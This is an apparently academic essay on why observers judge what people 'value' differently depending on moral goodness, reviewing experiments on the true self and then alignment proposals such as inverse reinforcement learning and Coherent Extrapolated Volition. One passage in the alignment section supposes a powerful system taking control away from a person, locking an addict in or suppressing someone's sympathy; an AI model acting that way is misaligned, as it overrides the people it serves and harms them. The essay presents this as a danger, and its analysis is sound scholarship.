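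Their own experiment, with 307 participants, is about a racist named Tom who sees a black man fall in the street. In some versions, Tom grew up learning to respect everyone and decided to become a racist as an adult. In others, he learned racism growing up on an isolated island. Tom either acts on his beliefs and spits on the man, or goes against them and helps him up.

Participants blamed Tom less for spitting if he had learned racism as a child (about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.6). A racist upbringing did not reduce their praise for helping. The true-self ratings followed a similar pattern, and a mediation analysis linked them to the ratings of praise and blame. These results support Newman and colleagues. But when Tom had chosen racism for himself, participants thought spitting expressed his true self much more than helping did. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that the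 theory that people expect the true self to be good seems to predict the opposite.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the theory. The stories about helping also say that Tom would usually have spat on the man, so helping is out of character for him as well as contrary to his convictions. Newman and colleagues claim only that observers favor good attitudes when all else is equal, which it isn't in these stories.

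Faraci and Shoemaker also mention Knobe's chairman. Observers say that he harmed the environment intentionally, and they don't seem to think he is good deep down. Newman and colleagues had already argued that his case is different. Researchers had asked about his general attitudes, such as whether he was for or against the environment, and observers can think a man has bad attitudes and still believe he has a better self underneath. This reply is consistent, but if observers believe the chairman has a better self and that belief doesn't affect their verdict on him, we need to know why such a belief affects their verdict on Jim.

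Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that observers give people the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person's agency could help explain what she did. Overwhelming rage can explain a broken window, and a racist upbringing can explain racism, but nothing outside the chairman seems to explain his greed. Observers may do this because they think others are good deep down. They may also just be generous, which is easy when the wrong was done to someone else. Faraci and Shoemaker observe that the man Tom spat on might be less forgiving.

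They don't discuss valuing in detail, but their suggestion applies naturally to the two Jims. The Jim among racists can blame his culture for his beliefs, so a generous observer can discount them and give more weight to his pull toward equality. The other Jim's bad attitude is an urge, and he can say that it got the better of him, as the angry man can. Observers would then reach the usual verdicts without assuming that everyone has a good true self. However, they should be less willing to say that Jim values equality if he had adopted racism on his own, as Tom does in some versions. Observers who believe in a good true self might still believe in Jim's in that case, although strong evidence of bad character could overturn that belief too.

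### Why the true self might seem good

People may think well of the true self because it belongs to a human being. Psychologists have described a "person-positivity bias", a tendency to see people, but not other things, favorably. Newman and colleagues connect this bias with research on young children, who expect even poor eyesight or a missing finger to improve with time but expect good traits to last. Strohminger and colleagues discuss the related possibility that believing in other people's goodness has benefits, such as making it easier to trust them.

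Self-flattery is a less likely explanation. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, one commentator suggests that the true self helps people defend their reputations, and another compares belief in it to people's optimism about their own abilities. Nina Strohminger replies that people also think well of other people's true selves. In most research, by contrast, people judge their own traits and conduct more favorably than other people's.

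Strohminger and colleagues lean toward explaining the belief in a good true self by psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are. People may see essences in general as good, not just those of human beings. For example, people judge that nations, rock bands, universities and conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. It's hard to see what anyone would gain from believing that all conferences are essentially good. The essentialist explanation also predicts that people will judge their own true selves and other people's in much the same way.

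In 2014, Newman and colleagues said they couldn't choose between these explanations, because all their experiments were about human beings. The research on nations and conferences favors essentialism, but it doesn't explain why people see essences as good, or why observers look especially for *moral* goodness in the true self, rather than talent or charm. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that people may think of morality as the purpose of a human life, as cutting is the purpose of a knife. Or they may pay close attention to one another's morals because relationships depend on them. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, see more change "deep down" than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory.

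Observers also differ in how much they care about morality. People who score high on measures of psychopathy don't treat moral traits as the most important part of someone's identity, while misanthropes still think the true self is good. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that observers attribute to the true self whatever they themselves value, which for most observers includes being moral.

These explanations have different implications for whether the ordinary concept of valuing is moralized. If observers think of the true self as a real part of the mind and merely expect it to be good, as they might expect a stranger to be honest, their concept of valuing could still be descriptive. This would resemble Kauppinen's account, except that observers would be imagining a hidden self instead of ordinary attitudes that the story leaves out. But if an attitude belongs to the true self partly because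 it is good, as the comparison with a purpose suggests, then the concept of valuing has moral content. Newman and colleagues say that moral opinions change how participants conceive of the agent's psychological states, which fits the descriptive reading. They also say that beliefs about the true self seem to have a moral component, which is compatible with either reading.

Strohminger and colleagues regard the true self as a fiction, partly because its supposed contents depend on the observer and because people keep believing in it regardless of the evidence. If they are right and the concept only describes a person's psychology, an observer who says that Jim values equality because of his true self is relying on a false belief about him. If goodness is part of the concept, she need not be mistaken about Jim's mind, but her claim is partly a judgment that equality is good.

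## Which tests can separate the explanations

All the explanations of the valuing asymmetry so far fit the original finding about the two Jims, but they predict different judgments in other cases. Researchers have tested some of these cases, but mostly by asking about the true self, so we have to infer what the answers imply about valuing.

### Endorsement without a moral difference

Whatever Jim rejects is either clearly good or clearly bad. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that the standard philosophical example of addiction has the same flaw. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Philosophers usually say this is because she rejects the craving, while Knobe says it is because heroin is bad. To separate the two explanations, he imagines that Sandra instead has a visceral aversion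 to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends use the drug and she wants to fit in. According to Knobe, people tend to count the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it.

The reversal isn't exact, because the original Sandra wants a very different life, while the new one mainly wants company and heroin is the easiest way to get it. The new Sandra may see nothing good in the drug itself, like Frankfurt's physician, who wanted a craving only because it would help his work. Watson and Smith could then agree that she doesn't value using heroin, without appealing to morality. In a closer reversal, Sandra would sincerely think that a life on heroin is the best one available and regard her aversion to it as squeamishness.

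In Knobe's third case, the competing desires don't differ morally. Sandra is a student who strongly desires to study subject A, so much that she stays up at night reading about it and writes about it in her journal. Whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that this is a big mistake and that she ought to concentrate on subject B, and she wants to stop wanting to study A. Knobe says that in cases like this, most people see the unreflective desire as part of the person's true self. If so, a desire can belong to the true self even when the person rejects it on reflection. He suggests that philosophers thought otherwise because the urges people reject in real life are usually bad ones.

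He cites no data for the claim about most people. The nearest figures are in the *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which describe an experiment where about 1,200 participants read about decisions in which a person's gut favored one option and her head the other. Some decisions were morally neutral, such as whether to buy a sandwich, and others involved something bad, such as stealing one. Participants said what the person authentically preferred and what revealed that preference.

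| Decision | Gut reveals the preference | Head reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.5% | 42.5% |
| Gut favors the bad option | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| Head favors the bad option | 45.9% | 14.7% |

In the neutral decisions, more participants chose the gut than the head, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was clearest for coffee and sandwiches, where 57 to 60 percent of those who chose between the two chose the gut, and it disappeared for decisions about recommending a product or changing a supplier. So observers may trust gut feelings about appetites but not about business. The other two rows support Knobe's larger point, because participants switched between head and gut depending on which one favored the bad option. But a person can favor an option on reflection without wishing the gut feeling away, so the experiment tests reflective judgment and not second-order desire.

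Observers also seem to rely more on reflection in some settings. *A qualitative study of true self judgments* (2025) analyzed how people explained their decisions about whether to follow a treatment preference that a patient expressed after serious cognitive decline. When the patient was someone else, participants often relied on rules of thumb, such as the rule that preferences better reflect the true self if they were formed when the person's cognition was stronger. When participants imagined themselves as the patient, they more often claimed direct access to their own true self. Losing some of the ability to reflect, as these patients have, is different from having an urge one disapproves of, but it would still be surprising if observers trusted reflection in a hospital and gave it no weight in a university.

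Another weakness of the student's case is that her interest in A comes with late nights, a journal and evident enthusiasm, while we know only that she thinks she ought to study B. She shows many of the signs of valuing A on Scheffler's account, or on a surface account. Participants may therefore be responding to how much of her life the interest occupies. Researchers could check this by making A a passing whim and giving B the journal and the late nights.

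Endorsement could still matter even if participants clearly judged that the student values A more than B. Suppose they rate how much she values A at 6 out of 7 on average when she is glad of her interest and 5 when she regrets it, and they rate B at 4. When she regrets her interest, A still scores higher than B, even though she endorses only B, but her regret has lowered A's rating by a point. To measure what endorsement contributes, researchers have to keep the desire the same and vary whether she approves of it, rather than compare it with a different attitude that she does approve of.

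The tests also have to ask what the student values, as well as what her true self is like. Someone might say that she is a poet deep down but values a secure income. If people often give such answers, results about her true self can't be treated as results about her values, and the answers would count against the proposal that observers treat whatever is in the true self as a value.

### Misanthropes, other countries and children

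An effect that appears only among optimistic Americans would more likely reflect their expectations than the concept of valuing. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether the effect is limited to such groups in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, although they too asked about the true self rather than valuing.

They first recruited 280 Americans and measured their misanthropy with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Each participant read descriptions of six people who had all changed for the better or all changed for the worse. Some participants predicted whether each person would go back to the old behavior, and the rest rated how true the new behavior was to the person's deepest self. More misanthropic participants were more likely to predict a return to bad behavior, but misanthropy had no detectable effect on the true-self ratings.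 Even the 39 or so participants with the highest misanthropy scores rated improvements as truer to the deepest self than deteriorations, with averages of 5.92 and 4.10 on the nine-point scale.

Participants might give such answers because the phrase "true self" sounds flattering, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a second study with another 280 people and asked about weakness of will instead. Observers more readily attribute weakness of will to someone who gives in to a bad impulse than to someone who gives in to a good one. Misanthropes showed this pattern as strongly as everyone else.

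These results suggest a way to test Kauppinen's charity account. If observers credit Jim with valuing equality because they expect people to have decent attitudes, those who expect less of people should show a smaller valuing asymmetry. If they credit him because of a belief about the true self, misanthropy should make little difference. Researchers would only have to add the misanthropy questions to the Jim stories. A null result wouldn't rule out the charity account, since the questions mostly measure distrust. A person can expect strangers to cheat her and still think they feel bad when they see suffering.

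De Freitas and colleagues then compared the United States with three countries where people tend to describe themselves more in terms of their relationships. Participants read about twelve changes, four good, four bad and four morally neutral, and said whether each came from the person's true self. The table shows the average number of good changes they attributed to the true self, and how strongly the kind of change affected their answers.

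| Country | Participants analyzed | Good changes traced to the true self, out of 4 | Effect of the kind of change (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 119 | 2.51 | 0.38 |
| Colombia | 204 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Singapore | 102 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| Russia | 126 | 2.15 | 0.29 |

In every country, participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad or neutral ones. Reluctance to say something nice about a bad person can't explain the difference between good and neutral changes, nor can it explain the Susan result. The gap between good and bad changes didn't differ significantly among the countries.

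The averages are less impressive, because Colombians and Singaporeans traced fewer than half of the good changes to the true self. Like Americans, they traced good changes to it more often than bad ones, but they did not generally believe that goodness comes from the true self. The samples outside the United States came from universities. In Singapore, 68 of the original 170 participants failed an attention check, which makes it harder to know whom the remaining 102 represent.

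In a commentary for Cognition and Culture, Lawrence Hirschfeld objects that the contrast between a true self and a superficial one presupposes choices that most people don't have. Radu Umbres adds that college-educated participants may differ from rural ones. Strohminger concedes in *Nina Strohminger’s response* that nobody has shown belief in a true self to be universal, and claims only that it is robust across several cultures. She answers Umbres that students in the countries studied do differ in how they conceive of the self in general, so the similarity in their answers about the true self is still informative. She also allows that people may see psychopaths, or members of groups they loathe, as bad at their core.

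The pattern may also depend on age. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues asked adults and children aged 8 to 10 in *Who am I?* how much a person would change if one of her moral beliefs changed. Adults thought she would change more if a good belief turned bad than if a bad one turned good, but children saw no difference. Adults' expectations about how the change would affect her friendships helped to explain their answers. If the valuing asymmetry has the same source, it should be missing or weak in children who already use the word "values" competently. That would suggest that people learn to associate goodness with identity from their social lives, although children might just acquire a moralized concept late.

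None of these studies shows whether the valuing asymmetry itself appears outside the United States. De Freitas and colleagues expect it to, because they think beliefs about the true self cause it, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Two senses of "values"

People may disagree about Jim because "values" has more than one sense. In 2013 Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described dual-character concepts, which have two sets of criteria, one of concrete features and one of the abstract values behind them. *Conflicting Intuitions* (Knobe 2026) gives the example of a biology professor who runs experiments and analyzes data all day but cares only about defending a dogma that has made her famous. She is a scientist by the concrete criteria, but it also seems right to say that she isn't truly a scientist, because she has no interest in finding the truth.

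Sentences that contrast the two senses are a good test for such concepts. Knobe reports that Guilherme Almeida and colleagues used them to study rules. Suppose a town bans making music at home after midnight to stop loud parties, and a woman comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly. People given cases like this tend to agree that she violated the rule in a narrow sense, but also that, if you think about what it really means to violate the rule, she did not truly violate it.

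A researcher could ask participants whether they agree with the same kind of statement about Jim: "There's a sense in which Jim clearly doesn't value equality, but if you think about what it really means to value something, he truly does." If they agree, "values" may have a dual character. This wouldn't yet explain the asymmetry, because the deeper sense might require only heartfelt attachment. In that case, participants should be just as willing to say that the other Jim truly values discrimination. The deeper sense explains the asymmetry only if it requires that the thing be worth valuing. The best way to test that is to ask about a racist with no inner conflict. If the moral reading is right, people should agree that he values discrimination in a narrow sense but deny that he truly values it.

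A single observer may also feel drawn to both answers without having two senses in mind. Knobe argues that this conflict within individuals explains much of the disagreement in studies of long-standing philosophical problems. In most such studies participants have to choose one answer, so a person who feels torn looks just like one who is sure. A few researchers have let people express both reactions:

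- Oisín Deery and colleagues asked participants to rate statements for and against the compatibility of free will with having values one didn't choose. Most people agreed with both kinds of statement, and those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other.
- Vilius Dranseika asked which of two ships was the original Ship of Theseus, the one repaired plank by plank or the one rebuilt from the old planks. When "both" was an option, most people took it.

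Knobe calls the evidence for his hypothesis moderate, and he limits the hypothesis to problems that philosophers have long disagreed about. The nature of valuing is arguably one of these problems, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same person feels both that Jim values equality and that he doesn't.

Another possibility is that different people have different concepts. *Self-Deception*, a study of how ordinary people understand that term, found competing intuitions that no standard definition could accommodate. It then examined whether people have more than one concept of self-deception.

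These possibilities matter for averages near the midpoint, such as the 4.41 that Newman and colleagues found when they asked whether Jim values equality, on a scale where 5 was the midpoint and lower numbers meant agreement. If 16 of 27 people had answered 2 and the other 11 had answered 8, the average would have been 4.44, but the standard deviation would have been nearly 3. The two stories' averages differed by 2.22 points, or about 1.1 standard deviations, so a typical standard deviation was about 2 points, which rules out a split that extreme. But 17 people answering 3 and 10 answering 7 would give an average of 4.48 and a standard deviation of 1.9, close to what Newman and colleagues found. A smooth spread of answers around the middle would also fit their results.

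Even a full list of participants' answers wouldn't be enough to separate the explanations. If participants have different concepts, they should fall into groups that each apply their own standard consistently across stories. If individuals have conflicting intuitions, many who disagree that Jim values equality should also agree, when asked separately, that something in them wants to say he does. If "values" has a dual character, people should accept the pair of sentences in one order and reject it in the other. If some participants are just unsure, their answers should change when they learn more about Jim.

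If people have conflicting intuitions, we would also need to explain how they choose which one to report. Knobe points out that this choice may be a separate process from the one that produces the intuitions. Mormons and visitors to a Manhattan park might both feel inclined to say that Susan values refraining and also inclined to deny it, then resolve the conflict differently. In that case, their moral opinions would affect which intuition they report, but would not be part of the concept of valuing or change what they believe about Susan.

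### Competence or error

If moral opinion affects the answers, observers may be applying a moralized concept, drawing conclusions about the agent's mind or making a mistake. They should respond differently to more information or to a challenge in each case.

If observers' answers depend on what they infer about the agent's mind, telling them what he thinks and feels should change those answers. Researchers could give half the participants a fuller description of each Jim that includes the attitudes Kauppinen wanted to ask about. If the descriptions make the two men's attitudes equally strong, and participants accept them, any gap between answers about the two men that came from guesses about those attitudes should close, while a gap that came from a moralized concept should remain.

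The difference should also remain if the cause is a stubborn bias, so the information test can't distinguish competence from error. To distinguish them, researchers could show the same people both stories side by side and ask them to justify any difference in their answers. People who have made a mistake will often withdraw it when they notice the inconsistency, while those with a moralized concept can reply that equality is worth valuing and discrimination isn't. However, some people may give up a judgment they still think is correct in order to look consistent.

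Another test could ask whether people who disagree about what Susan values must be making a mistake about her. Suppose two people know everything about Susan's mind but disagree about whether she values refraining from premarital sex, which only one of them thinks is wrong. If the concept of valuing is descriptive, one of them must be mistaken about Susan, unless the case is borderline, but if the concept is moralized, they could agree completely about her psychology and disagree only about whether premarital sex is wrong.

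A follow-up reported in the supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul* suggests that people wouldn't defend morality as a criterion. In it, 200 people considered decisions about right and wrong, such as whether to steal, and said what best reveals a person's authentic preference in general. About 56 percent chose gut instinct and 30 percent chose careful thought, but only 11.5 percent chose whatever is good or right. Yet in the main experiment, the moral quality of an option had a large effect (0.91 standard deviations) on what participants thought someone authentically preferred. The follow-up seems to count against a moralized concept, though people are often poor at stating the rules they follow, such as the grammar of their own language. Part of the large effect may also be sensible inference, since most people would rather buy a sandwich than steal one.

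In the same experiment, some participants imagined themselves making the decision and others imagined someone else making it. The difference between neutral and bad options was larger when participants imagined themselves (1.72 points, compared with 0.99). This is weak evidence against the essentialist explanation of the true self, which predicts similar judgments about oneself and others. Participants may have been drawing on what they know, since someone who has never wanted to steal has better evidence about her own preferences than about a stranger's.

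The next table sets out what each explanation predicts for four tests of the word "values".

| Explanation | Agent rejects a neutral desire instead of approving of it | Observers get matching descriptions of both agents' minds | Observers are misanthropic | Observers learn that agreeing doesn't mean approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing is approving on reflection | Ratings fall sharply | No moral gap | No moral gap | No moral gap |
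| Goodness is part of the concept | Ratings fall somewhat | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Observers interpret charitably | Ratings fall somewhat | Gap closes | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| "Values" conveys approval | Ratings fall if the concept includes endorsement | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| People assume a good true self | Little change, if Knobe is right | Gap remains unless the descriptions settle what each agent is like deep down | Gap remains | Gap remains |

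No single column separates all five explanations, and the entries are written as if only one explanation were correct. If two are partly right, a gap might shrink without closing.

### An experiment that would help

A more informative study would use pairs of conflicting attitudes and ask participants to rate separately how much the agent values each of the two things, not only the one she rejects. Participants could then say that she values both or neither.

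The moral quality of each thing then has to vary independently of endorsement. This is hard to arrange with the stories about Jim, in which a good urge always comes with a bad principle. The study needs conflicts between morally equal options, and not only neutral ones like the choice between majors. For example, a woman might believe she should spend her free evenings volunteering at a hospice, but be drawn to volunteering at an animal shelter instead and wish she weren't. Both are good, so if observers consistently say she values one more, its goodness is unlikely to be the reason.

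Researchers should also check that neutral topics are neutral to their participants. For a later study in *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 300 people first rated possible topics. The researchers wanted neutral topics on which people had fairly strong and divided preferences, whatever their politics, such as Macs and PCs or window and aisle seats. These topics may be too trivial for anyone to say that a person "values" one side, so a study of valuing would need weightier ones, such as living near family or traveling.

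With such materials, a simple model can separate the effects of endorsement and goodness. Let *E* be 1 if the agent endorses an attitude and 0 if she rejects it, and let *G* be 1 if its object is good and 0 if it is neutral. The expected rating is then *a* + *eE* + *gG*, where *e* is what endorsement adds and *g* is what goodness adds. If valuing is approving on reflection, *e* should be large and *g* zero. If Knobe's claim about second-order desires also holds for valuing, *e* should be about zero. The cluster proposal requires both to be positive. Bad objects need a separate term because badness may subtract more than goodness adds.

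Mikalonytė (2025), in *The Folk Concept of Art*, describes a study in which she and Markus Kneer told participants about a painting and varied whether someone made it intentionally, whether it was beautiful and whether critics recognized it, in all eight combinations. Each feature made people more willing to call the object art. Beauty or intention alone was enough, recognition alone was not, and no feature was necessary. A study of valuing could vary motivation, guilt, endorsement and goodness in the same way, which would test whether the features that Knobe and Roedder listed affect judgments of what people value as much as they supposed.

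Researchers should also ask participants what else they believe about the agent, as Kauppinen proposed. Half the participants should answer this before the question about valuing, and half after it. Combining this with the matching descriptions is safest, because researchers would then vary the background attitudes as well as measure them.

These tests need many more people than the 54 students who read about Jim. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 2 × (2.8/*d*)² people in each group. That is about 175 for a difference of 0.3, and nearly 1,600 for the 0.1 that Newman and colleagues observed when they made the agent evil. To find out whether goodness matters more for rejected attitudes than for endorsed ones, researchers have to compare two differences, which doubles the number needed in each group.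 A study that can detect only large effects could easily miss the one that separates two explanations, and researchers might then conclude that both fit.

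## How alignment proposals define the values a system should serve

Designers of AI systems already need a rule for deciding what someone values, though nobody has run the experiments that would best distinguish between the explanations of the valuing asymmetry. Some infer values from behavior, while others ask what a person would want after reflection. A few no longer treat preferences as the target of alignment.

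Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving for the drug, and the Jim who lives among racists wishes he could lose his pull toward equality. Each acts on an urge he rejects, so an alignment proposal based only on endorsement has to treat them alike. Yet most readers would probably want a system to help the addict, but not Jim, resist his urge.

### Values inferred from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each action a number in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The designer treats that function as the person's preferences or values.

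The program needs some assumption about how values lead to behavior. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of each action *a* proportional to an exponential:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the person, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action. When she has only two actions to choose from, *a* and *b*, the odds that she chooses *a* are exp(β(*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*))) to 1, so she makes more mistakes when the two are close in value.

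Suppose the parent who values fairness screams at her child on seven out of ten bad evenings. The odds are 7 to 3, so β times the difference in value is about 0.85. A lower β would imply a bigger difference, but screaming has the higher value for any positive β. The model allows for random slips, but not for someone who usually does what she values less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated mistakes of this kind lead to wrong inferences about what a person values.

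A program can also learn from what people say. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have extended the same formula to people's comparisons between options and to ordinary statements. But then the designer has to decide what the program should do when people's words and actions conflict.

A program might start with even odds between two hypotheses about an addict: taking the drug is worth one unit more to him than abstaining, or one unit less. Each time he takes the drug, the program multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β_act). Each time he says he would rather abstain, it divides them by exp(β_say). The two βs measure how reliably his actions and his statements follow his values. If he takes the drug ten times and says five times that he would rather not, the program will infer that he values taking it more than abstaining if β_say is less than twice β_act.

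A designer who sets β_say that high has in effect decided that what people say they value counts for more than what they do. With the same setting, the program would infer that Jim doesn't value equality.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program can't learn how reliable someone's actions and statements are just by watching her, no matter how long it watches. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which covers all the reasoning, habits and biases that lead from her values to her behavior. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer who knew π perfectly would still have to work out *p* and *R*.

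For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Listening to the person doesn't solve this problem, because speech is behavior that π already includes. All the explanations in this table fit a man who keeps taking a drug and complaining about it.

| What he values | How his values lead to his behavior |
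|---|---|
| Being sober | He plans sensibly, but the craving overpowers him |
| Not being sober | He plans as if his values were the reverse of what they are, and the craving overpowers him |
| Doing exactly what he does, complaints included | He always chooses what he values most at that moment |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine that has nothing to do with values |

Most of these are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The fixed routine is about as simple as an explanation can be, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behavior, and this one contains almost nothing else. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation adds little more than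 two minus signs to its program.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, since it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, and they admit that what counts as simple depends on the programming language. Even without this conjecture, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the addict values being sober or the opposite.

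They conclude that a program needs assumptions about which values people are likely to have or what counts as fairly reasonable behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and nobody can derive them from observation alone.

There may still be a fact about what someone values. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She might want money and have calculated that she probably holds the better cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. If valuing is a descriptive concept, facts about her reasoning could settle what she values, although one would still have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's mood.

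People often agree in their judgments of one another's values and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since they face the same problem as the program. The explanations of the valuing asymmetry suggest what some of these assumptions might be. Observers will treat the addict's craving as a malfunction whether they assume that people generally value what is good or that people value what they endorse. But they will treat Jim's pull toward equality as a sign of his values under the first assumption and as a malfunction under the second. Further observation of the addict or Jim couldn't show which assumption is correct.

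The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They conclude that any division of someone's behavior into values and errors also carries information about the cultural background of the person making it. The Mormons and the visitors to the Manhattan park may have made different assumptions when they read about Susan.

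Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific assumption, that people make good use of their limited time and mental resources. A program that relied on it would allow for mistakes but give more weight to choices a person had thought about for longer. It would then tie that person's preferences to how they would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". This works well for the parent's outbursts but less well for Huckleberry Finn, who thinks hard about his supposed duty to turn Jim in and then, on the spur of the moment, fails to do it. An addict may also spend days planning how to get his next dose, so long deliberation doesn't show that a person approves of what he is deliberating about.

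A wrong assumption could be dangerous in a powerful system. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that aims to satisfy a person's values will do better by taking control away from her if she pursues them badly. A system that was sure the addict values sobriety might lock him in, and one that was sure Jim values what he says he values might try to suppress his sympathy.

### What people would want if they knew more

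*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an AI system much more intelligent than any human. The system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed with one another.

He calls what someone would want in this sense her volition, and he contrasts it with her decision. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Evidence of someone's volition could include a complete record of their brain state, so the proposal doesn't depend on behavior alone. The designers still have to choose which changes to imagine.

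Yudkowsky deals with rejected urges mainly by appealing to a person's wish to be different. In his first example, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, killing Steve would not help Fred. In a harder version, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition, even though Fred consciously chose it.

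This seems right, but murder is also wrong, so the example has the same weakness as Watson's case of the mother and the bath. Jim, who wishes he could lose his pull toward equality, is a better test. Making him more the person he wishes he were would remove that pull, but giving him more knowledge might change his mind about race, and then he would want to keep it. He may well become an egalitarian if he gains the knowledge first, but if he first becomes the person he wishes he were, he may no longer care enough about the people his neighbors mistreat to be moved by what he learns.

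Yudkowsky lists these changes without putting them in order. He also says that someone's volition should take into account only the desires she would want it to. Present-day Jim would leave out his sympathy, which makes the bad outcome more likely.

Yudkowsky uses "humane" to mean what human beings wish they were, and he hopes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", though he says he isn't sure it does. This hope resembles the belief in a good true self, but here it has to be correct as a prediction of how people would change as they reflected. If some people would become more settled in their cruelty, their extrapolated volitions would include that cruelty, and only the requirement of broad agreement would stop the system from acting on it.

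Yudkowsky also suggests several reasons for a system to hold back. One is distance, or how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now. Another is spread, or how unpredictable the outcome of extrapolation is. A volition can also be muddled, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. He wants the system to need much less certainty to prevent something people would regret than to bring about something they can't yet understand. He is stricter about interference between friends. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because Yudkowsky thinks people are too inclined to interfere in one another's lives for their own good.

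Everyone gets an equal vote in this scheme, but the programmers must write the first procedure for extrapolating volitions. Yudkowsky hopes that people's extrapolated wishes would then be used to correct the procedure. He concedes that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each supported by the wishes it extrapolates.

In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or more ability to modify themselves. Better self-control would help the addict stay sober. It would also help Jim stop giving in to his sympathy, unless what he had learned had already changed his principles.

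### Disagreements among idealized selves

Yudkowsky's proposal resembles an older family of theories that includes Lewis's appeal to ideal conditions. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) discusses these theories, which hold that something is good for a person if an idealized version of her would advise her to pursue it. They refer to advice because the person and her idealized version have different needs. Someone who wants to see a movie should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no desire to look.

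"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" considers four objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994. The simplest is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many idealized versions who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way of making trade-offs.

Two of Sobel's objections concern how an ideal adviser would compare possible lives. If she can judge certain lives only by living them, and living one can prejudice her against another, she would have to live each life, forget it, and get all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so her final judgment might be unreliable. The process might also drive her insane. Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who had known a near-perfect existence might see the actual person's life as we would see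 our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways, and appoint some of them to a parliament where they would vote and make trades. The versions could then reach a decision without anyone having to live one life after another. The proposal doesn't clearly answer the worry that idealized versions would look down on ordinary lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that if most of the possible versions were insane, a parliament chosen at random would be too.

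They think imperfections matter less here than in a philosophical theory, because Yudkowsky's proposal is a way of finding out what people value and doesn't have to define it. This defense is fair if there is a fact for the parliament to discover. But Jim's parliament would probably favor equality if most of its members had left home and met new people, and racial loyalty if most had stayed. Without an independent standard for choosing members, the choice of members would determine what the parliament favors.

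In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky responds that a version of him who was addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the lives he might lead judged by his current values, including how much he cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later. This is sensible for someone whose current values are clear, but it doesn't help with Jim, because observers disagree about what he values now.

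### Giving weight to preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different way of using people's attitudes to their own desires. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI mostly infers preferences itself, but people build in the right assumptions. His central assumption is that preferences are comparisons people make in their own thinking, such as wishing they were rich instead of poor. A system could identify these comparisons by estimating how someone would answer short hypothetical questions that don't lead her to a new opinion.

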